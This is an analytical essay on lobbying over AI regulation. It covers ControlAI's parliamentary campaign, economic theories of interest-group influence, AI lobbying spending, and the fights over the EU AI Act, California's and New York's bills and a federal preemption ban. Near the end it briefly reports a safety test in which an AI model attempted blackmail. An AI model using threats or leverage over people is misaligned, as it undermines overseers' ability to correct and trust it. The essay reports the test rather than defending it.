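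Miotti replies that ControlAI often meets legislators who had never heard of extinction risk from AI and leaves with their support. García Martínez adds that people warned the campaign at the start that no legislator would sign such strong wording. Both points count against the idea that supporters already agreed and only needed a statement to sign. But legislators who are new to the subject can still be easy to convince, and some may already have distrusted technology companies.

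García Martínez knows that politeness can mislead, since parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. The campaign therefore looks for acts such as signing, introducing a colleague or sponsoring an event. These are better evidence than compliments, but signing is still easy when the government has promised the same thing. The signatories also want different results. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign's efforts in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in British AI as well as guardrails and formal recognition of the threat. An ally who wants Britain to build more AI may not support every measure that ControlAI thinks necessary.

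ControlAI could test its method without briefing fewer people. Its advisers cannot see everyone at once, so they could contact members in a random order and use the parliamentary record to compare those contacted early with those still waiting. Suppose each group had 850 members and one in ten accepted a meeting. If half of those briefed spoke about superintelligence when they otherwise would not have, the share of members speaking about it would be 5 percentage points higher in the early group, which would be easy to detect. If only a tenth did, the difference would be 1 point and could easily be chance. It would be even harder to detect if members talked to colleagues in the other group.

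### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They are open about their conflict of interest. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They published it and invited criticism for that reason.

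Several of the eight are hard to compare with ControlAI. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up local councillors, and Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts membership of parliamentary groups over 40 years. Three of the eight asked MPs to put their names to a specific position, and the assessment's figures allow a comparison of MPs alone.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per month |
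|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's statement | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | About 5½ years | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | 9.8 |

On this measure, ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the other two. It was faster than Zero Hour only if peers and members of devolved legislatures are also counted. That advantage may be partly due to timing, because campaigns often recruit their easiest supporters early and Zero Hour's rate is an average over more than five years.

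The assessment responds that ControlAI had a harder task. The other campaigns began with familiar issues, but when ControlAI started, the American congressman Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI. The People's Pledge also had a sympathetic press, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs in support of the Big Ask. It also asked for less, since its 412 MPs signed an early day motion, which is little more than a list of names.

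These are fair points, though the British government was already partly aware of the danger. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in a speech early in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and García Martínez quotes the speech to parliamentarians.

The assessment argues that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. That claim goes well beyond a comparison of signatures. The Big Ask matters because the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and Parliament passed it in 2008. ControlAI had not secured a law after a similar period. Groups can also lose the MPs they recruit. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

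### Asking for less, or asking officials

Some people who share ControlAI's concern would prefer to ask for narrower measures, such as mandatory testing or incident reports. Legislators can explain these to constituents without defending a forecast about superintelligence, and can clearly answer Ted Lieu's question about which harm a law would prevent. A government can also accept a testing rule without conceding that the industry's main goal should be illegal.

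A similar argument supports working quietly with officials. British civil servants work out the details of the bills that ministers introduce. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill and relying on its AI Security Institute to understand new models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An adviser who got one safety duty into that bill might achieve more than another hundred signatures would. Officials can also change their minds in private without appearing to give in to a campaign. But outsiders cannot check what quiet advisers have achieved, and AI companies already meet ministers far more often than campaigners do.

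ControlAI's main reply is that narrow rules would leave the greatest danger in place. It does not support moratoriums on data centres in the United States, because they would not stop somebody from building superintelligence elsewhere. Miotti argues that governments will make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence, and stay alert for years afterwards, only if their members understand why. García Martínez adds that a briefer who believes humanity could die out should tell legislators so, and that hiding this belief does not help them.

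Besides collecting signatures and using strong language, ControlAI has briefed the Prime Minister's office and, according to its *Campaign Statement*, presented a full draft bill there. The shutdown clause was a fairly narrow request. It would have applied to any AI system that endangered critical networks, whether or not anyone called it superintelligent, so ministers could not dismiss it by saying that experts disagree about how to define superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence depends on that definition, so the government can keep raising this objection for as long as experts disagree.

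## How do interest groups get their way if they do not change minds?

ControlAI was helping an existing supporter, Alex Sobel, when it got the shutdown amendment tabled, so it did not have to change his mind. Much of what interest groups do looks more like this than like persuasion. An interest group is an organisation, such as a company, trade association, union or campaign, that tries to influence policy. It may offer politicians money, do some of their work for them, or be present when others are not.

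### Paying for a decision

Economists often treat lobbying as an exchange. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) models trade policy this way. Industries offer contributions, and politicians choose the policy that makes *C* + *aW* largest, where *C* is contributions, *W* is public welfare and *a* is the weight politicians give to welfare.

Suppose a safety rule is worth 6 to the public as a whole, after subtracting the 10 it would cost one industry. A politician with *a* = 1 loses 6 by blocking the rule, so the industry can pay just over 6 to have it blocked and still come out almost 4 ahead. A politician with *a* = 2 would lose 12, and the industry will not pay more than 12 to avoid a cost of 10. The industry will pay only if *a* is below 10/6, or about 1.7.

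Everyone outside the industry gains 16 from this rule, so they could outbid the industry if they organised. In the model, if every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the offers cancel out and the government chooses what is best for the whole country. Money distorts policy when only some people can organise. A rule against a future catastrophe would benefit almost everybody a little and people not yet born a great deal, but it is hard to collect contributions from either group.

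Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, estimated the weight from American trade barriers in 1983. They found that the government gave a weight of about 0.98 to public welfare and 0.02 to contributions, which makes *a* about 49. Their working paper had put *a* between 50 and 88. At 49, the industry in the example would have to pay 294 to escape a cost of 10.

The model correctly predicted much of the pattern of trade protection, including the advantage of organised industries. But Goldberg and Maggi did not test it against a rival theory, and their estimate fits poorly with the view that industries buy trade policy. It implies that either American politicians were remarkably devoted to public welfare or lobbying mostly worked in some other way.

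Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, list further problems with the idea that groups trade contributions for votes. No court will enforce such a deal, so each side has to trust the other. The sums are also strangely small. One careful study of farm bills implied that farm groups could win a vote with an extra $180 in contributions in 1985, and $130 in 1990. And groups give most to legislators who already agree with them, although a group buying votes should focus on legislators who might otherwise vote against it.

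### Doing the work of allies

Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators have little time, so interest groups give free help, such as research, drafting and vote-counting, to those who already agree with them. They call this help a legislative subsidy. Suppose a bill needs 60 hours of work, and a legislator who supports it has an office that can spare only 40. If a lobbyist supplies the other 20, the bill gets written without anyone changing their mind.

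The same 20 hours of help would achieve less in other offices. An office that cared only slightly about the subject and had set aside 10 hours would still be 30 hours short after receiving the help, and an opponent would have no use for it. Groups should therefore spend most of their effort on their strongest allies, little on the undecided and none on opponents. They should also prefer allies who can get things done, such as committee chairs and party leaders.

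Lobbyists cannot fully control how a legislator's office uses the time they save it. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the office was going to write anyway, the staff may use the extra hours to work on an unrelated issue, such as farm policy. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying avoids this problem because it requires work from the office too. A lobbyist with a good idea for an amendment needs a staff member to work on it and a legislator to propose it, so the office gives more time to the lobbyist's issue and less to something else.

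The theory also explains why legislators listen to groups that have no money for elections. Legislators regularly invite think tanks and consumer groups to testify, although few of these groups have a political action committee (a fund that gives money to candidates) or a mass membership. Exchange theorists have trouble explaining what legislators get in return. According to the subsidy theory, legislators get research that would otherwise take their staff days to produce.

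Subsidising legislators' work can tilt policy as much as buying votes, though it sounds more innocent. Suppose two causes have equally sincere supporters in a legislature, and each needs 20 more hours of work to produce a bill. If only one cause has lobbyists to do that work, only that cause will get its bill. Voters who looked for corruption would find none, because every legislator had acted on a real conviction.

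It also offers another reason why lobbyists achieved so little in the experiments that assigned them to legislators at random. Those lobbyists had to approach many legislators they would normally leave alone, and a fact sheet saves a busy office little work.

Hall and Deardorff built their theory to explain habits scholars had already noticed, such as lobbyists favouring their friends, so those habits are weak evidence for it. Serlin and You (2026), in *Protection by Covariance*, derived a new prediction from the theory. If a steel company helps its local representative, the representative has more time and influence to use for the whole district, including a furniture factory that never hired a lobbyist. Industries should therefore have higher tariffs when they are located near others that lobby a lot.

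Serlin and You found this pattern in American tariffs from 1989 to 2016. A large increase in an industry's exposure to such neighbours (two standard deviations) was associated with tariffs higher by 17% or 24% of the average, depending on how they measured tariffs. The result was similar when they looked only at changes caused by redrawing congressional districts, which altered an industry's neighbours without any factories moving. Legislators whose local industries wanted many small tariff exemptions also sponsored more exemptions for other industries.

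These findings help explain Goldberg and Maggi's puzzle. If the furniture factory benefits from the steel company's lobbying, comparing the two makes lobbying look weaker than it is. But Serlin and You could not directly observe lobbyists helping legislators, so they inferred who worked with whom from the lobbyists' personal campaign contributions. Money may therefore account for some of what they attribute to free labour.

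### Getting into the room

A group that wants to help a legislator or argue with one usually needs access first. Access means a meeting with or a hearing from a decision-maker, which is not the same as influence. Donors get more access, but that could be because they give to politicians who would have welcomed them anyway.

Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, separated the two explanations with a field experiment in the summer of 2013. CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party. It asked each office for a meeting with about a dozen local CREDO members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. CREDO described them as donors in a third of the emails, chosen at random, and as constituents in the rest.

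| Most senior person who met the group | Described as constituents (127 offices) | Described as donors (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any of these or another senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone in the office | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors met more important people. The numbers are small, at eight of 64 offices (12.5%) against three of 127 (2.4%), but a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The result for members of Congress alone is less certain (*p* = 0.07). Donors were not much more likely to get a meeting of some kind, and the difference in the last row could easily be chance.

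CREDO did not tell any office that its members had given money to that particular politician. Offices may have hoped for a first donation, feared that the money would go to an opponent, or taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group was serious. People who hand a legislator a large cheque in person presumably do at least as well.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about whether the meetings affected legislation. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of them had never answered the emails.

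Logeart (2024), in *Does Access Mean Success?*, looked beyond meetings to changes in the law itself. The study covers 482 regulations that the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted on its own authority. The Commission publishes a draft of each regulation and invites comments for four weeks. Logeart compared the drafts with the final texts and looked for changes that matched a comment, first by searching for shared wording and then by using the language model GPT-4 to identify matches.

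Among similar comments, those from organisations that had met senior Commission figures had 22–29% higher odds of success. About 13% of organisations' comments succeeded, as classified by GPT-4, so 29% higher odds would raise the success rate only to about 16%. Organisations with one to three meetings did not do detectably better than those with none, while those with nine or more had about 50% higher odds.

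Logeart then asked whether meetings worked by conveying information or by building relationships. When a new Commission took office in December 2019, some of the people lobbyists knew left and others stayed. Organisations that had met those who stayed had about 60% higher odds of success under the new Commission. Meetings with those who left brought no detectable advantage, and neither did meetings held around the time of the draft, when organisations would have had the most relevant information to offer.

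Logeart calls this suggestive evidence that connections matter more than information. That seems about right, because the study matched comments on length, language and author, but meetings were not assigned at random. Information and connections are also hard to separate. An official who has dealt with a lobbyist for six years knows whether that lobbyist's figures are usually accurate, so a long relationship may work by making information believable.

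The European commissioners in Logeart's study do not run for office and have no campaigns to fund, and the regulations were mostly technical. Comments often succeeded by winning an exemption for one sector or by delaying a rule. The two studies together therefore do not show that donations lead to meetings and that those meetings lead to laws.

### Why influence is hard to measure

If groups mostly help legislators who already agree with them, those who meet a lobbyist will usually vote the lobbyist's way, but would have done so without the meeting. If a group instead gives money to wavering legislators, its contributions may appear to lose votes, because the recipients were less friendly to begin with than those who received nothing. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 review in which more than three-quarters of the research on money in politics was inconclusive or found the opposite of the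 expected effect.

Money may also influence legislators when no one donates. A legislator can treat a wealthy person well in the hope of a donation that never comes. Kalla and Broockman liken studying only actual contributions to concluding that guns play little part in robbery because robbers seldom fire them.

Influence is also hard to detect when groups lobby against each other. Suppose two industries fight over a bill, and each wins over ten legislators. The vote comes out as if neither had lobbied, although either industry would have done worse if it alone had stopped. A researcher who compares heavily lobbied bills with bills that drew little lobbying may find no difference and wrongly conclude that both industries wasted their money.

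Interest groups' greatest success may be keeping a bill from ever appearing, which leaves no record. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, came closer to observing this than most researchers by using records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups must report which bills they lobby on and which side they take. Lobbying did not win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, and it predicted outcomes best when groups lobbied against a bill. A study of votes alone would have missed this pattern. The pattern does not prove influence, because groups may be good at guessing which bills will fail.

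### Does business usually win?

Business has more lobbyists and more meetings than anyone else, but it did not win more often than other groups in a study of EU legislation published in 2015. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall interviewed Commission officials about 70 proposals from 2008 to 2010 and recorded what 1,043 lobbying organisations and companies wanted on 112 disputed points. They counted a group as a winner if the final law was closer to its position than the existing law had been.

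| | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen groups | 65% | 12% |
| Business | 39% | 44% |

Their explanation is that business was usually defending existing rules, while citizen groups wanted changes that the EU was already moving towards. Most proposals tightened consumer or environmental rules, the Commission and the European Parliament tended to favour them, and nearly all eventually passed in some form.

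This is also the main reason to doubt that the figures measure influence. Suppose the strictness of a law runs from 0 to 10 and the current law is at 0, where industry wants it to stay. Citizen groups want 10. The Commission proposes 8, and industry's lobbying reduces that to 5. Citizen groups have gained five points and industry has lost five, so the study would count this as a win for citizen groups, even though the law would have been at 8 without industry's lobbying.

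Dür and colleagues answered part of the objection by adjusting for how far each group's position was from the Commission's. Citizen groups still did better. But the adjustment cannot capture proposals that business stopped or softened before the Commission published them. A reader with experience of lobbying for business commented under the researchers' article that companies ask for more than they expect to get, and that a minor concession that looks like a defeat can be worth millions of euros. Another reader asked whether some citizen groups were fronts for business. The researchers had found a few, all in extractive industries such as mining, and had reclassified them.

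Stevens's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting* examines the earlier stage, when groups try to put subjects on the agenda or keep them off. It covers 56 policy issues and draws on interviews with 37 Commission officials and 148 interest group representatives. Citizen groups had more influence than business, but only when the media covered them, and business did worse as coverage grew. The study relies partly on groups' own opinions of their influence, and campaigners may be readier than companies to claim credit.

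Logeart cites two other European studies of environmental consultations in which business groups did better, in one case even when they lacked expertise on the subject. The gaps in Logeart's own data were modest. GPT-4 classified 15% of comments from business associations as successful, compared with 14% from non-governmental organisations and 12% from individual companies. Environmental groups did best, at 21%, though that figure is based on only 160 comments.

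Given these studies, we can't safely assume that the side with more lobbyists wins. Business seems to do best on technical points that attract no publicity, and citizen groups on public questions where officials already lean their way. AI safety rules can be of either kind. A ban on superintelligence makes headlines, while the definition of a reportable incident is a technical detail that a company's lawyer can settle quickly with an official.

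### The size of the AI lobby

In the United States, 3,570 lobbyists reported working on AI in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022, according to *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026). They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business association, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

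Many lobbyists work for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 (82%), and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the other 1,094 (18%).

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). They earned a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38% more than a year earlier. Spending by the main developers continued to rise in 2026. The table shows what they spent on federal lobbying from April to June, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

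| Company | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Together they spent about $15 million in three months. Anthropic spent over $3.5 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025, and OpenAI spent more that quarter than in any previous one.

British records count ministers' meetings instead of money. lgonza and the co-author, whose links to ControlAI give them an interest in the comparison, found 314 meetings about AI at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) between October 2024 and December 2025, or about five a week. Voices from inside the industry outnumbered those from outside it by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

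The imbalance began early in the Labour government's term. From July to December 2024, ministers and senior officials held 161 recorded meetings with five large technology companies and two of the sector's lobby groups, according to Democracy for Sale's *Revealed*. The imbalance is not unique to AI. Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that business outnumbered charities and consumer groups by 23 to 1 in meetings at six economic departments. At the Treasury, charities and consumer groups made up 2.3% of attendees. The 23 to 1 ratio and DSIT's ratio use different categories, since universities count as outside the industry in one and may not count at all in the other, so they do not show that DSIT is nearly three times as open.

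### Safety, civil-rights, labour and copyright groups

We know much less about the size of the groups that want stricter rules. In their 1,094 pairings, Tanglis and O'Grady put safety campaigns, civil-rights organisations and unions in the same category as universities, many of which lobby for research funding. Nobody appears to have published total staff or budgets for each kind of group, so comparing their funding with the industry's would be guesswork.

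ControlAI, one of the few interest groups whose staff numbers are public, had between 9 and 15 full-time employees during 2025 and early 2026, according to lgonza and the co-author. It had roughly one recorded meeting with a minister about AI, compared with at least 530 for the industry across all departments. It employed no outside lobbyists, while twelve AI organisations did, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each used three lobbying firms.

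Copyright holders have far more resources, but Tanglis and O'Grady count many of them on the business side. Media and entertainment companies accounted for 434 pairings. The companies include Meta and Google, which train AI models, and the newspaper owner News Corp and the film company Netflix, whose work such models may be trained on. All 434 pairings are counted as business, even when these companies disagree about copyright.

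The same applies to many other clients. The American Hospital Association and Walmart each had 28 AI lobbyists in 2025, and hospitals and Walmart both buy AI more than they build it. A hospital might welcome a law that makes developers responsible for a faulty model. Developers don't all want the same thing either, and Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 covered AI safety standards and export controls. So the 82% doesn't measure opposition to regulation.

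### What the totals leave out

The American figures overstate the AI lobby in two respects. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in 2025 adds as much to the count of lobbyists as one who worked on nothing else. Lobbyists also report one sum for each client, covering every subject they worked on, so Meta's $5.99 million includes spending on privacy and children's safety.

In other respects, the lobbying totals understate interest groups' influence. Tanglis and O'Grady searched disclosures for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "data center", so they would have missed a lobbyist who wrote only "energy infrastructure". A former chairman of the federal energy regulator runs a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in discussions with the organisation that runs the power grid in all or part of 13 states, and nobody has to report this as lobbying Congress. The totals also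 exclude election spending by super PACs, the American committees that may spend without limit but may not give money to candidates.

British records have larger gaps. MPs do not have to disclose their meetings, the register of lobbyists covers only outside consultants, and conversations with ministers' political advisers go unrecorded. The records that do exist are published late. DSIT published its ministers' January to March 2026 meetings on 3 July, so anyone who wanted to answer what companies had told ministers in January was about six months behind.

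None of these records shows what a group asked for. If Congress required lobbyists to name each bill and state their position on it, as Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin do, researchers could distinguish a hospital association that wants clearer rules from a developer trying to stop a bill. They could then check whether the bills that AI companies opposed were the ones that never reached the floor.

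## What did lobbying do to actual AI laws?

Companies and campaigners have fought over AI laws in the European Union, California, New York and the US Senate. Drafts, letters and votes show what changed in each case, but they seldom prove that lobbying caused the change, because ministers, governors and senators often had their own reasons to want it.

### What organisations wanted from the EU AI Act

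The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on its main terms in December 2023. In the first half of 2020, before drafting the Act, the Commission asked organisations what they wanted. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 of the replies. The organisations rated six concerns about AI, such as discrimination, and six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important).

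| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

In the Commission's consultation, businesses wanted lighter rules than everyone else, especially in countries with strong AI industries, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. That rating commits a company to very little, because a company that says it values human oversight can still fight the clause that requires it. A technology trade association warned in the same consultation that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation".

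The replies also predate ChatGPT by more than two years. They contain little about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and were later the subject of the hardest fight over the law.

### France, Germany and general-purpose models

The plans for these models changed repeatedly.

| Date | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
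| June 2023, Parliament's position | Binding duties on developers, including checks on fundamental rights |
| November 2023, joint paper by France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct, at first without sanctions |
| December 2023, final deal | Transparency duties for developers, and stricter duties for models trained with the most computing power |

OpenAI was lobbying on the EU's AI Act before the European Parliament settled its position. Documents published in Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) show that the company tried to weaken the law while publicly calling for stronger guardrails. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU’s AI Act* reports that several amendments OpenAI proposed ended up in the text.

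Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, attributes the later changes mainly to two start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in office, O had said that Europe needed more regulation. A year later he helped launch an open letter against the draft. More than 160 executives signed it, warning of compliance costs and disproportionate liability (*Sovereign Large Language Models*, 2025).

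Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models. The three governments took the same position in their joint paper, stating that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to Rinke in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. This match is the best evidence that the start-ups influenced the governments. There is also a written boast by Stanislas Polu, who founded another French start-up and dined with President Macron, about saying something one week and hearing it announced at the highest level the next.

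The governments had their own reasons. The joint paper objected to "un-tested norms", and the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, wanted innovation-friendly rules. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concludes that the three governments were essentially protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron as lobbying openly for exemptions that would help Mistral. The start-ups may mainly have supplied technical arguments for a policy that the French and German governments already favoured, which is close to what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

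Corporate Europe Observatory calls the December deal a major victory for the developers of the most advanced systems. That is fair if we compare the deal with the Parliament's position, since negotiators dropped most of the binding duties. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable". But the Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for these models, and the three governments had asked for codes of conduct without initial sanctions, whereas the deal imposed binding duties backed by fines. It was closer to the position of Carme Artigas, the Spanish official who negotiated for the member states. IAPP (2023) reported that Artigas said in November that negotiators should be open to changing the rules for these models while keeping the transparency requirements.

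### The code of practice

The AI Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2024 and 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be removed from the list of risks that developers must check for. The third draft moved it to an optional list.

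The same draft softened the copyright rules. Developers no longer had to conduct due diligence on the copyright status of data they got from others, and only had to make reasonable efforts to get information about that status.

Identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a shared source, but not that the drafters followed them. The American government was also pressing the Commission to relax the code, and the Commission had promised that the code would add no extra burden. Still, the companies asked for a specific change and the next draft included it, which is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings.

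The two sides also disagree about who had more access. Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, which was true, since nearly 400 organisations took part. But the developers had their own workshops with the people leading the drafting, while civil-society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

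The developers could also refuse to sign. A code that no large developer had signed would have been worthless, and one campaigner said that the drafters wanted to concede "enough to get them to sign". When the Commission published the final code in July 2025, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to sign and Meta refused. Loss of control stayed on the mandatory list throughout. The companies' demonstrable wins were on discrimination and copyright, so this case is weak evidence of how hard they would fight over catastrophic risk.

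### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Both bills covered only the largest developers, required safety plans and protected whistleblowers.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
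| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days |
| Anthropic's position | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed the bill |

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did investors and several Democratic members of Congress from California. The three companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and the bill would have made such commitments legally binding (Fortune, 2024).

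Lobbying changed the text of SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic sent the bill's sponsor, Wiener, a list of objections. In August Wiener dropped a proposed state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. He publicly credited Anthropic with some of the changes, which makes the effect of lobbying clearer here than in most cases.

It is harder to say whether lobbying caused the veto. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Companies had made similar arguments, but a governor whose state depends on the technology industry for tax revenue could also reach that view without being lobbied.

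After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, and Wiener built SB 53 around its recommendations. Anthropic (2025) cited the group's work when it endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025. KQED (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reported that two industry groups, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber for Progress, still opposed the bill. Albergotti (2025) wrote that other AI companies saw even this milder bill as a first step towards heavier regulation.

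SB 53 became law without the industry's agreement. Compared with SB 1047, it had milder terms, expert backing and one prominent corporate supporter, and AI had advanced for another year. Any of these differences could have swayed Newsom. Removing the audit and the shutdown requirement probably mattered most, because those were the expensive parts, but two bills are too few to separate the causes.

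In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that restore part of what Wiener gave up. Under SB 813, the state will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither includes a shutdown requirement.

### New York's RAISE Act

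New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, written by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, a sponsor who later ran for Congress, was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

A governor of New York can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. They bargain in private, and the governor has most of the power because she can threaten a veto. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after its sponsors agreed to replace much of it with language from California's SB 53. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much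 shorter than California's 15 days, and gained a new state office to oversee developers.

Hochul presented the result as a common standard for two leading technology states. Companies also wanted a common standard, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow than two. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, has described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which enough states pass similar laws, acceptable to the industry, to amount to a national standard. Lehane said the strategy had already succeeded in California and New York, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026).

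Lobbyists have good reason to exaggerate their success, and the timing in California doesn't support Lehane's claim. If Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, OpenAI could have endorsed it no earlier than the last days before it passed. In New York, the final text moved towards what companies wanted, but no public record shows who proposed which amendment. Hochul could have chosen California's wording simply because another large state had already adopted it.

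CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that by June 2026 the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Companies may have blocked the strict bills. Sponsors may also have learned from the veto of SB 1047 what a governor would sign. If so, lobbying in 2024 weakened bills in 2025 before anyone had lobbied against them.

The rules the industry will accept have also changed. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill that required outside audits in addition to the duties imposed in California and New York. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico this was a pleasant surprise.

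### The 99–1 vote

Republican leaders tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House narrowly passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The ban was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state law, but it set no federal standard to replace the state laws. The Senate's version instead threatened states with the loss of federal broadband money. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

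Several groups that rarely work together had opposed the ban.

- Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote to Congress against it, as did more than 260 state legislators. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Senate leaders.
- Child-safety groups feared losing state laws on chatbots and online harm, and musicians and other creators wanted to keep laws against unauthorised copies of their voices and likenesses.
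- Populist conservatives, such as Steve Bannon and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, saw the ban as a gift to large technology companies. Greene had voted for the House bill, then said she had not known that the ban was in it and that it violated states' rights.
- AI safety groups opposed it because states were the only governments in the country passing rules for frontier developers.

*Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the ban, which annoyed the White House. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against the ban on grounds of AI risk in a newspaper essay that June, citing a test in which Anthropic's newest model attempted blackmail.

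The margin greatly exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Days earlier, its supporters had thought they could win. Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main advocate, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying it would still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

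Blackburn was willing to make a deal on the ban as long as it protected particular groups of people, and withdrew when those groups and their allies said that it didn't. This helps to show that protecting them mattered more to her than states' rights or catastrophic AI. Someone who opposed the ban on the principle of states' rights would not have accepted it for five years, and the exemptions did nothing for laws like SB 53, which would have ruled out the deal for anyone worried about catastrophic AI.

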